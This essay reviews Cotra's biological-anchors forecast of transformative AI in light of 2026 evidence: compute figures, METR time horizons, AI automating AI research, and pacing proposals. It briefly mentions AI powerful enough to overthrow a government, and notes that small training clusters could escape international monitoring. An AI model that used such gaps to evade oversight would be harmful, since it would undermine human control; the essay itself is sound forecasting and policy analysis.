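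The error damages the affordability reading most, because 2052 was the output of those trends. It also damages the central estimate, because only an equally large delay could offset a large mistake inside the model. Cotra had argued that the delays and shortcuts outside her model roughly cancelled, and she gave no reason to expect such a delay. The upper bound still holds, since faster progress makes TAI by 2052 more likely, but it was much looser than necessary.

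The evidence on Yudkowsky's view is mixed. One poorly researched input moved the forecast date by a decade or more, which supports his suspicion that such models can produce almost any answer. But he also doubted that forecasters could use effective compute to measure progress, and it has remained useful for that.

#### Two warnings about the inputs

Marius Hobbhahn criticised Cotra's model for using single values for chip prices and algorithmic progress. He had two more years of data than she did and expected faster algorithmic progress. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of early 2026. Using a range of rates of algorithmic progress would have widened the curve and made early dates more probable. A formal test of that range might also have shown her which input most needed research.

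The commenter David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), found a problem with the forecast's starting point. Cotra had compared kidneys with dialysis machines, leaves with solar panels, and brains with a computer chip to judge how far engineered systems fall short of natural ones. Most of those comparisons have little to do with the learning algorithms of 2020, so someone using them 20 years earlier or later would have reached a very similar estimate.

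This matters because the model assumes its starting requirement applies to 2020 methods. If the same number had described 2000 methods, halving it every two years would have made the 2020 requirement a thousand times lower. But Cotra based her estimates of training data on machine learning trends from around 2020, so the objection applies to only part of the requirement. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had not heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

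### Whether scaled training keeps working

The upper bound depends on the premise that a model not too different from GPT-3 can become transformative with enough compute. Yudkowsky suspected that such a model's prediction error would level off fairly soon. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. OpenAI's record goes back to GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss fell over time at both companies.

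This is good evidence against an early plateau, though it isn't an exact test of what Yudkowsky imagined, because both companies kept changing their methods.

Pretraining is also only the first stage. As Kaplan notes, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches models to solve science problems and write code. From 2024, developers used much more reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. Cotra's framework does not account for compute spent on answering. Astral Codex Ten calls this change interesting but too small to be the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky predicted. One critic disagreed, pointing out that progress sped up even though GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Whether this counts as a paradigm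 shift matters little for the upper bound, since the new methods build on large pretrained models and make success more likely.

Whether the speed-up will keep growing matters more. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist noted that, on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, and its progress was roughly steady before and after. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research, but nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got earlier. If so, the faster pace may last, but it is weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

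### How little compute current models use

According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Other developers have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to do so.

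Cotra's trends imply that a project could afford about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. Most Claude models used less than a seventh of that. The table compares these models with her anchors. The middle column uses her schedule for algorithmic progress, and the next column assumes that methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, without her limits.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2026, Cotra's schedule (FLOP) | With threefold yearly progress (FLOP) | Last figure compared with 10²⁶ |
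|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | One-seventh |
| Short-horizon | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 140 times |
| Medium-horizon | 4 × 10³³ | 4 × 10³¹ | 400,000 times |
| Long-horizon | 10³⁷ | 1.4 × 10³⁵ | 1.4 billion times |

With the faster rate, developers have already passed the lifetime anchor's median without producing TAI, which is a reason to lower that anchor's weight. They are still far from the other anchors' medians.

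Yet these models can do long tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models could reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about one hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

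METR's time horizon describes what a trained model can do, whereas Cotra's effective horizon length concerns feedback during training. But current models can do some day-long tasks, and training them took hundreds of thousands of times less compute than her medium-horizon anchor requires. Even if training the largest models took 10²⁷ FLOP, the anchor would still require about 40,000 times more.

This supports the premise that some routes need less compute and that developers will take them. Predicting text gives feedback after every token, and many of the programming and mathematics problems used in reinforcement learning have answers that a computer can check. Training on both seems to teach models some skills that they can use on tasks far longer than the ones they trained on. Cotra had expected researchers to learn how to train models this way, though probably later.

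Astral Codex Ten instead concludes from METR's data that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not become AGI. But the anchor concerns feedback during training, and no developer is known to have used the compute it requires. A brain-sized model trained with frequent feedback might still be enough for AGI.

The distinction between a route that needs less compute and the big model path can also disappear when algorithms improve quickly. If a developer creates TAI in 2028 with 10²⁷ FLOP, and methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, the run would be equivalent to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods, close to the short-horizon anchor's median of 10³¹. One person could call this a new low-compute route that Cotra missed, while another could say that her short-horizon anchor was right and her forecast of algorithmic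 progress was wrong.

### Why this is not yet transformative AI

A 27-hour time horizon applies to tasks with checkable answers and a 50% success rate, so it does not mean that a model can replace a person for 27 hours of any work. METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier.

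Data from inside the companies show a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark extrapolations with the tasks that OpenAI and Google staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times the one observed at Google. These ratios are rough because the extrapolation relies on METR scores inferred from a separate index of capabilities, but only a very large error in that conversion would remove the gap. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

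These results matter for Cotra's original standard of a virtual remote worker. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI better than any human expert by 2030, but he denies that current models already meet such a standard. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. He has argued for more than a year that models lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

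The failures on open-ended work are better evidence that TAI is absent than slow economic growth would be. Growth could stay slow after TAI arrives if firms are slow to adopt it, but the failures limit what even an eager employer could do with the software.

### Whether compute still sets the pace

If short training tasks can teach enough skills for AI to take over AI research, the remaining progress might need little extra hardware. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers this his main disagreement with Kokotajlo. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems use a fixed supply of chips and data to improve their successors. If the loop continues for many orders of magnitude, it might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at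 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues for the loop by comparing AI research with mathematics. AI has become extremely good at well-defined mathematical problems, but Toby Ord has objected that little evidence shows it can ask important questions or find new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want a training recipe that works and can measure whether it does. He thinks much of the work is persistent trial and error and combining known ideas. For example, a researcher at an AI company told him that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from ideas already available.

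Anthropic reports that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. But METR's test of evaluation design suggests that some of the remaining work may be harder to automate, because the researcher first has to decide what is worth measuring.

Dividing progress into hardware and algorithms may also make algorithmic progress look more independent of hardware than it is. Many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and by four times at 10²⁵ FLOP. If training runs stopped growing, researchers would lose some of the threefold yearly gain. Davidson agrees that this weakens the case for a software feedback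 loop, but thinks the effect is small if companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, as he suspects they do.

A company can use less than 10²⁶ FLOP for a final training run and far more on the experiments needed to design it. According to a summary in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms and that AI might speed up algorithmic research without much larger training runs. He added that compute remains an important foundation for research. Small final runs therefore show that Cotra's requirement may be too high, but not that a company could succeed with few chips.

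Governments and companies could still delay transformative AI without changing the supply of compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety work. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The chips would remain affordable, so the whole delay would add to the time between compute becoming affordable and transformative AI arriving. A one-year delay hardly matters to a forecast with a median of 2052, but it could be a large share of the remaining time if Kokotajlo is right.

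### Arrival forecasts at the end of 2026

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

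Erdil is much more cautious. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation is 2040. By the end of 2027 he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

All these events are at least as demanding as Cotra's virtual remote worker in some respects, though Christiano's event concerns power more than economic growth. Interpolating her curve gives about a 6% chance that the compute for TAI would be affordable before 2029. Erdil gives more than three times that probability to a more capable kind of AI, and his median is 12 years earlier than hers.

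Patel and Erdil therefore disagree about the next few years, but both of their medians are consistent with the upper bound. Few active forecasters still treat 2052 as a central estimate. Astral Codex Ten found that by early 2026 most forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that later dates mainly came from people who expected current methods to fail. This is a change in forecasters' opinions, which have been wrong before. If Erdil's doubts about the feedback loop are right and progress on open-ended work stays slow, the early dates could turn out to be wrong without contradicting the upper bound.

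### Who could use a bound that was decades too late

If TAI arrives in 2030, a soft upper bound of 2052 would be correct but 22 years after the actual date. How useful that bound was to a reader in 2020 would depend on what they already believed and how long their preparations took.

Someone who had given TAI a 10% chance by mid-century could learn a lot from an argument that the chance was at least 50%. If they needed ten years to train specialists or build an institution, and started in 2020, they would be ready in 2030. Someone who treated 2052 as the expected date might not start until 2042. The bound offered nothing new to readers who already expected TAI around 2030, and it would have misled any who moved their forecasts later because of it.

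Policymakers had to be especially careful with a bound on compute, because an upper bound on what TAI requires does not identify a safe amount. Cotra's lowest anchor had a median of 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, so a regulator who took her figures as minimums might have ignored every model trained so far. When Anthropic supported a California bill, it described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation. McCandlish now warns that this threshold can miss capable models, and since June 2026 the company has recommended 10²⁵. backslashN raised a related problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If small clusters are enough to train dangerous models, inspectors may not find them.

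The report was also useful to forecasters because they could replace its inputs. Crox, for example, identified which growth rates had been wrong. Astral Codex Ten finds this encouraging, since correcting a few numbers turns an outdated forecast into a plausible one. It also criticises people who treated the model's flaws as a reason to stop worrying, when the errors could just as easily have made the forecast date too late.

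A LessWrong critic was harsher, arguing that a forecast should be judged by whether it was right, that Yudkowsky's was much better, and that Cotra's report probably made effective altruists' decisions worse. Whether it did depends on what they would otherwise have believed. The report helped anyone who would have dismissed TAI this century and harmed anyone who would have followed the advisers expecting it within 10 to 20 years, but nobody has counted how many people were in each group. The bound was most useful for persuading sceptics to start preparing for TAI, and least useful for deciding how quickly to complete those preparations.

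### Observations that would settle the disagreements

Developers could test whether scaled training keeps working by publishing the compute, pretraining loss and open-ended task results of successive models trained with the same methods. If loss keeps falling but models still can't design a useful evaluation, better text prediction may not be enough. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026, developers would reach the medium-horizon anchor's median in about 2032. If several runs of that size fail to produce a competent remote worker, the upper bound will lose much of its support.

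No one can tell whether a route requiring less compute came first until someone develops TAI. The developer would need to disclose the training compute, and researchers would need to estimate how much more compute the same result would have required with 2020 methods. A total near 10³¹ FLOP would fit the short-horizon anchor. A total of 10²⁸ would mean that nearly all of Cotra's distribution was too high. If the system depended on a major component outside neural networks, Yudkowsky would have been right about the method even if the total matched an anchor.

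The most useful evidence for deciding between Erdil and Kokotajlo would be the rate of algorithmic progress at a company whose research compute stayed constant while AI did more of the work. Davidson has asked companies to publish the data needed to study this, and a cap like the one Larsen and Dean propose could also provide evidence. Erdil's case would be stronger if progress slowed in proportion to the missing chips, and Kokotajlo's would be stronger if AI systems doing the research kept up the pace for many orders of magnitude.

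Naam's comparison can help show whether something other than compute is holding AI back. If the time horizons observed inside companies catch up with those on benchmarks, the remaining obstacles were probably temporary. If the gap keeps growing while training compute rises, developers are more likely to be short of good feedback on messy work. If a government blocked a system that was ready to be trained or released, the evidence would be different, because the company would have the chips, the data and a tested design but no permission to proceed.
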